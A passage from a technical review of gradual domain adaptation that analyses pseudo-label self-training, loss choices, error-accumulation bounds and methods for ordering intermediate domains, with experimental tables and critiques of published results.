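which is smallest when $q = p$. The old model therefore already minimises it on every example, whatever the data look like. In gradient descent, the force on the model's score is $q - p$, which is zero at the start. With the hard label 1 it is $q - 1$, or −0.3 for the 70% example, and training pushes the score up.

Researchers on ordinary self-training have often concluded that soft labels work better. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) cites earlier work in which soft labels did better because they reduced overfitting to wrong labels. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) argues that errors accumulate faster with hard labels, because hard labels don't show the next model which labels were doubtful. Neither point conflicts with the argument about the minimum. In practice, a student often differs from its teacher or trains with noise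 that the teacher did not have, so it can learn from soft labels. But gradual adaptation needs the boundary to move at every step, and soft labels pull the new model back towards the old one.

*DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, offers another explanation for differences between hard and soft labels. It argues that the two should work equally well for a perfectly *calibrated* model, meaning one that is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, so a difference would be a sign of poor calibration. Models do tend to be badly calibrated after a shift, but I would not expect this to explain all of the difference in gradual self-training. Even when a perfectly calibrated model makes a prediction with 70% confidence, a hard label trains it towards 100% confidence, while a soft label trains it towards 70%.

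### Why the theory needs a bounded loss

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and the loss function determines how much they affect the model. The ramp loss never exceeds 1 for a single example. The more common *hinge loss* is the same for correct answers but keeps growing as the score moves further to the wrong side.

In the one-dimensional example, the ramp and hinge losses give different results when the drift is 1.2 and the slope is again at most 1. At the first step, class A fills [1.2, 2.2], and the old boundary at 2 mislabels a fifth of it. Minimizing the ramp loss leaves those wrong labels unfitted and puts the boundary between 3 and 3.2, inside the true gap. The hinge loss on the mislabelled points grows as the boundary moves further past them, so minimizing it puts the boundary at 2.8. That still separates the classes, but it lags behind the drift. At the second step, 60% of class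 A lies beyond 2.8, and retraining with the hinge loss moves the boundary back to 2.2, below all the data. With the ramp loss, the old boundary mislabels at most 40% of class A at that step, and retraining again moves it into the true gap.

Retraining can therefore correct wrong labels if they are a minority within a well-separated class. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves a related result for models first trained on noisy labels, with no drift. In one of its examples, retraining on the model's own hard labels raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%.

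A few distant outliers can do even more damage under the hinge loss. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the source model uses only the horizontal coordinate and mislabels a small share of the data, say 1%. These mislabeled points are outliers at a height of 99 or −99, while the other 99% lie at 1 or −1, depending on their class. Height alone would classify every point correctly. But under the hinge loss, each example's effect on the weight for height is proportional to its height, so the 1% with wrong labels exactly cancel the 99% with right ones, and the weight stays at zero. One step later, the horizontal coordinates of the 99% have changed sign, and the model is wrong on every point. Under the ramp loss, a model that used height and disagreed with the outliers' wrong labels would have had a loss of only 0.01.

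This third ingredient has much less practical support than the other two. The 2020 experiments trained the image networks with cross-entropy, which is unbounded like the hinge loss, and Kumar and colleagues note that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimise. For direct adaptation, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) keeps hard labels but replaces cross-entropy with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels.

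### The 2020 experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared four procedures: the source model without adaptation, self-training directly on the target, self-training on all the unlabelled data pooled together, and gradual self-training. Besides Rotated MNIST and Portraits, they used a synthetic dataset with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, whose centres and spreads changed over 10 intermediate domains. The source and each intermediate domain had 500 examples. They used small convolutional networks for the images and logistic regression for the Gaussian data.

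The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with 90% confidence intervals for the mean of five runs.

| Method | Gaussian | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 47.7 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.6 |
| Direct self-training | 49.6 ± 0.0 | 33.0 ± 2.2 | 76.9 ± 2.1 |
| Pooled self-training | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 38.0 ± 1.6 | 78.9 ± 3.0 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |

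The pooled version is the most informative comparison because it used the same unlabelled examples and the same number of self-training rounds as the gradual version, so the main difference is the order of the examples. Following the order raised accuracy by about 50 points on Rotated MNIST but only 5 on Portraits and 6 on the Gaussian data. Direct self-training also had as many rounds. It had as many unlabelled examples on the two synthetic datasets, but fewer on Portraits because the number of photographs from 1969 to 1973 is limited.

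The ranking stayed the same under several changes to the settings. Without the confidence filter, gradual self-training fell to 80.3% on Rotated MNIST and 81.7% on Portraits, still ahead of the alternatives. With windows of 1,000 images instead of 2,000, it reached 90.4% and 83.8%. Training every method for 50% more epochs on Portraits left the gradual version at 83.9% but raised the direct one to 80.7%, reducing the gap from about 7 points to about 3. Part of the original advantage on real photographs may therefore have come from stopping the direct method's training early.

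### Removing one ingredient at a time

A second experiment removed hard labels or regularisation. For the image networks, regularisation meant *dropout*, which randomly switches off half of a layer's units during training, and *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and spread of the current batch. All versions started from a source model trained without regularisation, so that any difference would come from the self-training. Because of this starting point, the full method scores lower on the images here than in the main comparison.

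| Version | Gaussian | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, regularised | 90.5 ± 1.9 | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 1.8 |
| Hard labels, not regularised | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 45.8 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 1.0 |
| Hard labels, regularised | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 2.5 | 82.6 ± 0.8 |

On Rotated MNIST, either using soft labels or removing regularisation lowered accuracy by almost 40 points. On Portraits, soft labels lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points and the confidence intervals just touch, so the evidence for hard labels on real data is weak. The evidence for regularisation is stronger, but the experiment switched off dropout and batch normalisation together. Batch normalisation also adjusts the network to the statistics of each new domain, which may help for reasons unrelated to margins.

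Later papers do not always use the stronger result as their baseline. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* lists gradual self-training at 83.8% on Rotated MNIST and 82.6% on Portraits. Those figures match the ablation rather than the main comparison, where gradual self-training reached 87.9% and 83.8%.

To test whether more data could replace regularisation, Kumar and colleagues took $N$ MNIST images and rotated all of them by 3 degrees at a time, up to 60 degrees. Every step therefore used the same digits.

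| Version | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 28.3 ± 1.4 | 29.9 ± 2.5 | 33.9 ± 2.6 |
| Gradual, not regularised | 55.7 ± 3.9 | 53.6 ± 4.0 | 55.1 ± 3.9 |
| Gradual, regularised | 93.1 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 2.4 | 87.4 ± 3.1 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the unregularised model, as expected from the rescaling argument. The gap between the two models narrowed from 37 points to 32, but only because the regularised model got worse.

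Further regularisation seems to bring small gains. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) added sharpness-aware minimisation to networks that already used dropout, batch normalisation and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. With it, the accuracy of gradual self-training rose from 93.8% to 94.5% on Rotated MNIST and from 93.3% to 94.2% on Portraits. Both gains are smaller than the reported variation between runs.

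The baseline in that work, a larger network without any adaptation, scored 86.4% on Portraits, above the 83.8% that gradual self-training reached in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same target photographs, but it suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of adaptation method.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a longer chain on Portraits, with 20,000 intermediate images instead of 14,000 and the next 2,000 as the target. Gradual self-training reached only 60.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for pooled self-training and 56.5% for direct self-training.

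## How error accumulates along the chain

Two theorems limit how far pseudo-label errors can grow in gradual self-training. The first, from 2020, allows each step to multiply the error, while the second, from 2022, allows each step only to add to it. The additive limit looks much better for long chains, but only the multiplicative one shows that adapting a model beats leaving it unchanged, and it does so only for short chains that start from a nearly perfect model.

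### What can go wrong in one step

Kumar and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose slope is at most $R$. A point has zero ramp loss when its score is at least 1 on the correct side, so training aims for a margin of $1/R$. In every domain, some classifier of this kind must have a low ramp loss, although it can be a different one each time. The class proportions must not change. And no point may move as far as the margin in one step, so $R\Delta < 1$, where $\Delta$ is the class-by-class $W_\infty$ distance. If the current model has loss $L_t$ on its own domain, the retrained model's loss on the next domain satisfies

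$$L_{t+1} \leq \frac{2}{1-R\Delta}\,L_t + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain, $B$ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square size of the inputs, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.

The first step of the proof is to bound the fraction of pseudo-labels that are wrong. Moving a point by $\Delta$ changes its score by at most $R\Delta$, so the old model can mislabel a moved point only if it already got that point wrong or got it right by a score of at most $R\Delta$. Each such point had a ramp loss of at least $1 - R\Delta$ before the move. Since the average loss was $L_t$, these points make up at most $L_t/(1-R\Delta)$ of the data. With a loss of 0.01, at most 1.1% of the new pseudo-labels are wrong if $R\Delta = 0.1$, but up to 10% could be if $R\Delta = 0.9$.

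The factor of 2 comes from retraining on pseudo-labels. The best classifier for the new domain has loss $\alpha^*$ on the true labels. Its loss on the pseudo-labels is higher by at most the fraction of pseudo-labels that are wrong, because the ramp loss never exceeds 1 per example. The retrained model's loss on the pseudo-labels is no higher than the best classifier's. Its loss on the true labels can be higher than its loss on the pseudo-labels by up to the same fraction, so the bound includes that fraction twice.

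Over $T$ steps, and ignoring sampling error, the bound becomes

$$L_T \leq \Big(\frac{2}{1-R\Delta}\Big)^{T+1} \alpha_0,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a limit on the source loss that is no smaller than any domain's $\alpha^*$. With $R\Delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.01$, each step multiplies the bound by 2.2. It reaches 0.24 after three steps and 1.20 after five, when it no longer limits anything. Smaller steps do not rescue it, because the factor is at least 2 however small $\Delta$ is.

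Sampling error makes the bound much worse. If the two classes are equally common and some allowed classifier separates them with zero loss, $BR$ must be at least 1. With 2,000 examples per domain, as on Portraits, and a 5% chance of failure, the last term in the one-step bound is then at least 0.15. After a second step at $R\Delta = 0.1$, sampling error alone contributes at least 0.48, about the error rate of a coin toss. Reducing the one-step term to 0.01 would take roughly 450,000 examples per domain. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for the experiments that Kumar and colleagues ran, and is best read as a description of how errors spread when data are plentiful.

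The bound stays at zero for any number of steps if the classes are perfectly separable in every domain, the source loss is zero, and data are unlimited.

### An example of exponential growth

Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-dimensional chain, with $R = 1$, on which the error grows exponentially even with unlimited data. Half of the data belongs to class −1 and stays at −10. The class-1 points start at 1, except for a small group that the model mislabels because it lies just left of the boundary at 0. Every two steps, a batch of class-1 points moves from 1 to 0.5 and then across the boundary to join the mislabelled group. Each batch is larger than the last, and the boundary never moves.

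The positions printed in the paper need correcting. In the paper, the mislabelled group is at −0.1 and the first batch is half as large as the group. If the group is 1% of the data, after the first step the boundary at 0 has a loss of $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0115$ on the pseudo-labels. A boundary at −5, which reverses the group's wrong labels, has a loss of 0.0100. Retraining would therefore move the boundary to −5 and correct every mistake at once.

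With the group at −0.4 instead, the boundary at 0 has a loss of 0.0085, which is lower than the alternative's, so it stays at 0. The chain still meets every condition of the theorem. No point moves more than 0.9 in one step, the class proportions are constant, and a boundary at −5 would have zero true loss throughout. If each batch is half the size of the mislabelled group, the error grows as follows.

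| Steps | Share of data mislabelled | $W_1$ path length so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 11.4% | 0.15 |

Placing the group closer to −0.5 allows batches almost as large as the group itself. Growth then approaches a doubling every two steps, the rate Kumar and colleagues state, so their conclusion still holds after the correction.

The example is contrived, since the points have to cross in batches of just the right size. With $R\Delta = 0.9$, the error in the table grows by a factor of only about 1.2 per step, while the theorem allows a factor of 20. So exponential growth is possible under these assumptions, but the true worst-case rate may be well below $2/(1-R\Delta)$.

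### Two cases without compounding

Kumar and colleagues prove that, without drift, $T$ rounds of self-training can raise the loss to at most $(T+1)\alpha_0$. The limit holds because the retrained model fits the old model's labels at least as well as the old model did, so its loss on those labels never rises above $\alpha_0$. Each point whose label changes has a loss of 1, so at most a share $\alpha_0$ of the labels can change per round. A source loss of 0.01 could grow to 0.21 in 20 rounds. This argument fails under drift because drift keeps bringing new points close to the boundary.

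Self-training can increase the loss even without drift. Suppose that class −1 lies far to the left, the boundary is at 0, and $R = 1$. One percent of the data belongs to class 1 but lies just left of the boundary, another 0.9% lies at 1, and the rest of class 1 lies at 2. The source model's loss is 0.010. Retraining moves the boundary to about 0.99, because that gives the mislabeled 1% a full margin at the expense of the slightly smaller group at 1. The true loss rises to 0.019. Kumar and colleagues report more generally that one round of self-training without drift can double the loss.

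Their analysis of two round Gaussian clouds, under the limit on drift described earlier, gives a much more favourable result. The best classifier's boundary lies halfway between the centres, at right angles to the line joining them. At each step, the learner considers only classifiers close to the previous one and picks the one that keeps the unlabelled data furthest from its boundary. With unlimited data, it finds exactly the best classifier for the target, regardless of the number of steps.

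The starting model need not be exact either. Its direction can be wrong by about 14 degrees, and the first step removes the error completely. The best direction can also turn by about 14 degrees per step, so the two classes could swap positions in 13 steps. The source model would then misclassify nearly every point it once got right, while the adapted model would be as accurate as the overlap between the clouds allows.

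The symmetry of the clouds keeps errors from building up here. The wrong pseudo-labels on one side of the boundary mirror those on the other, and the dense part of each cloud pulls the boundary back to the best position. The search must stay local because the unlabelled objective has other minima, some of them bad. Kumar and colleagues assume the learner finds the best classifier nearby and leave open whether ordinary self-training does. Their Gaussian experiment was less idealized, with limited data and clouds that were not round.

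### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Kumar and colleagues concluded that a bound without exponential growth would need either stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they thought the second unlikely to help. Two years later, Wang and colleagues published such a bound for gradual self-training under assumptions that look weaker. It covers any loss with a bounded slope, allows every $W_p$, and does not fix the class proportions. He and colleagues restate it in their longer treatment:

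$$L_T(h_T) \leq L_0(h_0) + O\Big(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\Big) + \tilde{O}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\Big).$$

$\Delta$ is now the average distance between consecutive joint distributions, so $T\Delta$ is the path length. $O$ hides constants, and $\tilde{O}$ also hides logarithms.

Most of the bound comes from summing the changes in loss at each step. By the distance-to-loss lemma, moving a fixed model to the next domain raises its loss by at most $K\sqrt{R^2+1}\,\Delta$. Retraining it there on $n$ pseudo-labelled examples changes the loss by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over $T$ steps, these changes add up to the terms in $T\Delta$ and $T/\sqrt{n}$.

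The last term comes from treating the whole chain as one stream of $nT$ examples. Wang and colleagues show that the final model's loss on the target differs from its average loss over all the domains by at most about half of $K\sqrt{R^2+1}\,T\Delta$. A result from online learning theory adds a sampling term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but bounding the average loss still requires the same step-by-step sum as before.

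The exponential example fits within this bound because the two theorems use different distances. Under $W_\infty$, no step in the example is longer than 0.9, however many points move. Under $W_1$, a step's length scales with the mass that moves, so the growing batches lengthen the path as the error grows, as the table shows. After 12 steps, the source loss plus $\sqrt{2}$ times the path length is 0.22, above the true loss of 0.11. Every batch moves left, so the $W_1$ path length equals the direct distance between the two ends.

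The example without drift is harder to reconcile with the additive bound. With $\Delta = 0$ and unlimited data, the bound would keep the loss at 0.010, but self-training raised it to 0.019. This discrepancy arises because the retraining stage of the proof assumes that the new model gives exactly the same output as the old one on every training example. That is reasonable if the old model's raw outputs serve as labels, but hard labels and a limited slope are meant to change those outputs. He and colleagues describe hard labelling as a small modification of the loss function, but its effect on this proof is large, and the additive bound does not hold in general for the algorithm that worked in the experiments.

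### Compared with leaving the model alone

The same lemma applies directly to a source model that nobody adapts. If $D$ is the distance from source to target, then

$$L_T(h_0) \leq L_0(h_0) + K\sqrt{R^2+1}\,D.$$

Since $D \leq T\Delta$, the unadapted model's bound is never higher than the bound obtained by summing over single steps, even with the constants included, and it has no sampling terms. On a geodesic, where $D = T\Delta$, the two bounds differ only by the sampling error that adaptation adds. This result follows in two lines from the published lemma, but Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues compare their bound with the 2020 bound, not with the source model's. The result is less surprising because the proof assumes that retraining leaves the model's outputs on the training data unchanged.

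An upper bound on error does not determine how well a method works, so the additive theorem is consistent with gradual self-training's large lead over the source model on Rotated MNIST. However, the theorem cannot explain that lead.

The 2020 theorem can distinguish the two, but only over a narrow range. The first half of its proof also applies to the source model, whose error is at most $\alpha_0/(1-RD)$ as long as the total drift is smaller than the margin. The table compares all three limits for $R = 2$, steps of 0.05 and a source loss of 0.01, with $K = 1$ and no sampling error.

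| Steps | Adapted, multiplicative bound | Adapted, additive bound | Source model, margin argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 29 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 65 | 1.13 | no limit |

For the first nine steps, the source model has the best guarantee. At the tenth, the total drift equals the margin and that guarantee disappears, but by then both bounds for the adapted model exceed 1.

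Larger steps and a better source model change the result. Suppose the data drift by twice the margin in total, the classes stay perfectly separable, and the source loss is 0.001. A source model can be wrong on every point after such a drift. Two equal steps would each be as long as the margin, which the theorem does not allow. With three steps, $R\Delta = 2/3$ and each step multiplies the loss by at most 6, so the final loss is at most $216 \times 0.001 \approx 0.22$. With four steps the bound is 0.26, and with ten it is above 9. Here the theorem does prove that adapting can beat leaving the model alone. The number of steps involves a trade-off, because each step must be well below the margin but also adds a factor of at least 2 to the bound.

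Later papers have mostly built on these two bounds. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) restates the exponential bound and considers gradual self-training unsuitable when neighbouring domains are far apart. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) calls the change from exponential to linear dependence on the number of domains an improvement. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) still identifies the accumulated shift and the spread of pseudo-label errors as important factors in gradual self-training.

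Some newer methods have their own error bounds. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* uses optimal transport between feature distributions to derive a bound for a model that follows a continuous path through feature space. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) restricts which nearby distributions count as possible next domains, and notes that it could not guarantee a good bound without this restriction. These results concern other algorithms, so they do not settle how fast errors can grow in ordinary gradual self-training.

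### The recommended number of steps

Wang and colleagues use the additive bound to recommend a number of steps:

$$T^* = \max\Big\{\frac{D}{\Delta},\ \tilde{O}\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{1+\Delta\sqrt{n}}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The second expression comes from minimising $T\Delta + T/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nT}$ with $\Delta$ held fixed. Without the hidden factors, the minimum is at

$$T = \Big(\frac{1}{2(1+\Delta\sqrt{n})}\Big)^{2/3},$$

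which is never more than 0.63. For 2,000 examples per domain and steps of 0.05, it is 0.29. A chain needs at least one step, so in practice the first expression decides. With a source and target one unit apart, $D/\Delta = 20$, which is just the smallest number of steps of that size that can reach the target. If the steps are 0.1 long, the formula gives 10, and if they are 0.01 long, it gives 100. It does not determine which step size is best.

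A developer who can place domains anywhere along a geodesic can choose the step size. The path length is then $D$ for any number of steps, and only the sampling terms vary. With 2,000 examples per domain and all constants set to 1, these terms add up to 0.04 for a single step and 0.45 for 20 steps, so the bound, taken literally, is lowest for direct adaptation.

The hidden factors could greatly change this answer. For a three-layer network, the last term of the bound includes a factor of $(\log nT)^{7/2}$. If we restore it and keep every other constant at 1, the minimum for steps of 0.05 moves from 0.29 to about 45. But the bound at that minimum is about 20, which is vacuous because the ramp loss cannot exceed 1.

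The $1/\sqrt{nT}$ term, which shrinks as the chain gets longer, is also unnecessary. Both papers first derive the step-by-step sum, which lacks this term and rises with every added step. They set it aside because experiments had found that a moderate number of steps works best. But the sum is a valid bound under the same assumptions, and adding a positive term only makes it looser, so the resulting dip in the curve is not evidence that longer chains help.

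The experimental pattern appears to be real. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of examples per step on versions of the four standard benchmarks, averaging 20 runs for each setting. Their version of Portraits ran from a source of 1905–1930 to a target of 2010–2013. On all four, the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. The trade-off in the 2020 theorem is a more plausible explanation than the additive bound. With too few steps, the data move past the margin before the model can adapt, and with too many, the model retrains on its own mistakes more often than it needs to.

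He and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not determine the exact number of steps, and they choose it by tuning. They take the target examples with the most confident pseudo-labels, treat those labels as correct, and keep the number of steps that scores best on them. This works only if the confident pseudo-labels are mostly right. A chain that has gone wrong can also produce confident mistakes, and tuning would then tend to select the number of steps that reproduces them.

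## Choosing and ordering intermediate domains

The unlabelled data need an order before a developer can choose the number of steps. Yearbook portraits can be ordered by year, but other collections are a single unsorted pool, perhaps because privacy rules keep the dates out, or a set of batches with no record of which came first.

### What the order is worth

Chen and Chao (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, measured how much accuracy is lost when the intermediate data has no order. They divided the intermediate images of the 60-degree Rotated MNIST into domains at random and ran gradual self-training through them to the target. Accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 87.9% when the images were in order of angle. On Portraits, a random order gave 81.1%, only 2.7 points below the 83.8% for images sorted by year. Order may matter less on Portraits because the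 source model already labels three-quarters of the target portraits correctly, but only a third of the rotated digits.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) hypothesizes that iterative self-training can work on intermediate samples without annotations of how far each has shifted. One way to try this is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time on the remaining examples it is most confident about. When Chen and Chao ordered the data this way, accuracy was 45.5% on Rotated MNIST and 79.3% on Portraits, a dataset of real photographs, where a random order did slightly better. They found that confidence favours easy examples, which are not necessarily the least shifted. A round 0, for example, looks much the same rotated by 5 degrees or by 50, so a model may pick both early.

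### Sorting a pool of examples

Chen and Chao's own method, the *intermediate domain labeler*, takes the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data, the unsorted pool and the desired number of domains. It returns the pool cut into an ordered sequence of equal-sized domains, which any gradual method can then use. The first stage gives each example a rough position between source and target:

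1. Train a network, the *discriminator*, to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. Score every example in the pool by how source-like it looks.
3. Move the highest-scoring examples to the source side and the lowest-scoring ones to the target side.
4. Retrain the discriminator on the two enlarged sides, and repeat until the pool is empty.

The repetition matters because a discriminator trained only on digits rotated by about 0 or 60 degrees has little basis for ranking digits rotated by 25 degrees against those rotated by 35. After several rounds, its training data includes digits much nearer the middle of the range.

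A second stage refines this order with a *cycle-consistency* test. The current model self-trains on a candidate for the next domain, then self-trains back on the current domain. If its predictions there still match the original pseudo-labels, training on the candidate has preserved the model's ability to distinguish the classes. Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so the labeler gives each remaining example a weight, starting from its rough score, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between predictions and pseudo-labels. The examples with the highest weights become the next domain, and the labeler repeats the process from there.

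The table gives target accuracy in per cent after gradual self-training on each sequence.

| Order of the intermediate data | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5 ± 2.0 | 81.1 ± 1.8 |
| Random, refined | 57.5 ± 2.7 | 82.5 ± 2.2 |
| Relative distance to source and target features | 72.4 ± 3.1 | 81.9 ± 0.8 |
| Discriminator, trained once | 82.1 ± 2.7 | 82.3 ± 0.9 |
| Discriminator, retrained each round | 85.7 ± 2.7 | 83.4 ± 0.8 |
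| Discriminator, retrained each round, refined | 87.5 ± 2.0 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Recorded angle or year | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |
| Recorded angle or year, refined | 93.3 ± 2.3 | 85.8 ± 0.4 |

The labeler roughly matches the recorded order on Rotated MNIST and may slightly beat it on Portraits. Refining the recorded order also improves it, by 5 points on Rotated MNIST. People write at different slants, so the recorded angle only approximates how far a digit is actually turned. On Portraits, the refined order correlates with the year at 0.73, and Chen and Chao suggest that it follows changes in hairstyle, glasses and smiles more smoothly than ordering by year does.

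If the batches are intact and only their order is missing, the first stage is enough. Sorting them by average score recovered the true order perfectly.

The labeler is less reliable when the pool extends beyond the range between source and target. A digit at 70 degrees looks more like the 60-degree target than the upright source, so the discriminator places it near the target end of the chain, although it lies past the target. When Chen and Chao widened the intermediate range to span −30 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell to 77.0% with the recorded order, and refinement raised it only to 81.3%.

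Too small a pool of intermediate data can also reduce accuracy. With 30% of the data, correctly indexed, accuracy dropped by about 14 points on Rotated MNIST and 5 on Portraits. Adding more images with random indexes lowered accuracy further on Rotated MNIST but raised it somewhat on Portraits. When the labeler assigned the indexes, the extra images improved accuracy on both datasets.

In the experiment with the most difficult pool, the source was CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and the target was STL, a similar set. The pool was STL's extra unlabelled images, which included unknown classes. Self-training on the target and the whole pool reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 61.1%. The labeler reached 78.1%, but only after a confidence filter had removed 80% of the pool. The same filter with a confidence-based order reached 77.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from discarding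 data.

Passing the cycle test does not prove that the labels are right. In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, a model that uses only the horizontal coordinate mislabels every target point but still reproduces every source label on the way back. The results are also hard to judge because Chen and Chao tuned the labeler's settings on held-out target data, which a developer without target labels could not do.

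### Sorting batches by distance from the source

If the data are already in batches, a developer can measure the distance between batches instead of scoring single examples. *Enhancing Continuous Domain Adaptation with Multi-Path Transfer Curriculum* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called W-MPOT, which takes a labelled source, an unlabelled target and a set of unlabelled candidate domains. The method computes a regularised Wasserstein distance from the source to each candidate, discards every candidate that is further from the source than the target is, and sorts the rest from nearest to furthest.

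W-MPOT then moves the source data along the chain. A transport plan matches source examples to points in the first intermediate domain, and each example moves to the weighted average of its matched points. The examples keep their labels as they move from domain to domain, so W-MPOT needs no pseudo-labels. The developer then trains a classifier or regression model on the labelled examples in their final positions.

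Small errors in the plans still add up. To limit this, W-MPOT computes a second route through the candidates and penalises disagreement between the two. If $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are the two final transport plans, $X$ lists the points of the domain they map to, and $N$ is the number of source examples, the penalty is

$$\lVert N\gamma X - N\gamma' X \rVert^2,$$

the sum of squared distances between the two places where the routes put each source example. This should reduce errors peculiar to one route. Both routes start and end in the same domains, however, so they can also agree on a wrong matching.

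Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- *Alzheimer's MRI.* The task is to sort slices of brain scans into five disease categories. The source has 190 slices from people aged 50 to 70, and six older age groups up to 92 have 50 slices each.
- *Batteries.* The task is to predict the capacity of lithium-ion batteries from voltage measurements. The source data come from batteries at 5% charge, with nine further domains between 10% and 50% and 67 samples in each.
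- *Rotated MNIST.* The source is upright, and five further domains run from 18 to 90 degrees, with 1,000 images each.

The comparison used two intermediate domains and averaged results over 100 repetitions. AGST is another gradual self-training method. Accuracies are percentages, and a lower battery error is better.

| Method | Alzheimer's MRI, accuracy | Batteries, mean squared error | Rotated MNIST, accuracy |
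|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 41.2 | 0.3731 | 48.1 |
| AGST | 57.3 | 0.3534 | 76.2 |
| Gradual self-training | 64.5 | 0.1068 | 87.9 |
| Optimal transport along one route | 82.6 | 0.0209 | 75.6 |
| W-MPOT, two routes | 88.3 | 0.0185 | 89.1 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 54.1% in accuracy on the scans and a 94.7% reduction in error on the batteries. These figures match relative improvements over AGST, which is far from the best alternative on either dataset. Compared with optimal transport along one route, the method gains 5.7 percentage points on the scans and reduces error on the batteries by about 11%. The Rotated MNIST comparison is also doubtful. The 87.9% for gradual self-training equals the 2020 result on the 60-degree version, which used smaller steps and more images, so it may not come from a new run.

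Sorting the domains by Wasserstein distance performed about as well as sorting them by the true age, charge or angle. On the battery data, it also gave consistently lower error than leaving the domains unsorted.

### Same distance, different direction

All three datasets drift in one direction from the source, so they could not expose the rule's main weakness, which is that distance measures how far a domain is from the source but not in which direction.

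Suppose the source is at 0 degrees, the target is at 60, and there are candidate domains every 10 degrees from −30 to 50. If distance grows with the angle between domains, a digit set at −30 is as far from the source as one at 30. W-MPOT would keep both, because each is closer to the source than the target is. Depending on how W-MPOT breaks ties, its sorted chain could run 10, −10, 20, −20, 30, −30, 40, 50. With the final step to the target, this path covers 300 degrees instead of 60. Its longest step, from −30 to 40, is 70 degrees, longer than the direct jump the chain was supposed to avoid.

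The theoretical argument for the rule does not cover this case. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that one order of two intermediate domains gives a tighter error bound than the other, but they assume that the first domain is nearer to the source and the second is nearer to the target. Sorting by distance from the source checks only the first half of that assumption. The bound of Wang and colleagues depends on the sum of the distances between consecutive domains, and each domain's distance from the source does not determine that sum.

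Measuring each candidate's distance to the target as well would remove most of the problem. The detour through a candidate $I$ is

$$W(P_0, I) + W(I, P_T) - W(P_0, P_T),$$

which is zero for a domain on a shortest path. In the example, the detour through 30 degrees is zero and the detour through −30 is 60. With real samples the estimate is noisy, especially with batches of 50 scans, so a small positive detour is weak evidence against a domain.

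### Learning which domains to visit

*Reinforced Domain Selection for Continuous Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses distances to the target and allows the path to skip domains. The method takes a labelled source, an unlabelled target and a pool of unlabelled intermediate domains, and returns a path and a trained classifier.

One network learns features that the domains share, and a classifier trained on the source labels uses these. A second network learns features that differ between domains, and the method measures Wasserstein distances on them. A policy network then processes the candidate intermediate domains one at a time. It takes the features of the last selected domain, the candidate and the target, and outputs the probability of selecting the candidate.

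The reward used to train the policy requires no target labels. Skipping a candidate gives zero reward. Selecting one gives an infinite penalty unless it is closer to both the last selected domain and the target than those two are to each other. Otherwise, the reward is higher when the candidate's distances to them are smaller. This rule excludes candidates that lie in the wrong direction or beyond the target. In the rotation example, with the source at 0 degrees and the target at 60, a candidate at −30 fails because it is 90 degrees from the target, and one at 70 fails because it is 70 degrees from the source.

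With candidate domains at 18, 36, 54 and 72 degrees and the target at 90, the learned path included 18 and 54. With another candidate at 90 and the target at 108, it included 18, 54 and 90. Liu, Tang and colleagues say that skipping redundant domains avoids unnecessary errors. However, the reward uses only distances, so it doesn't measure whether skipping a domain makes the classifier more accurate.

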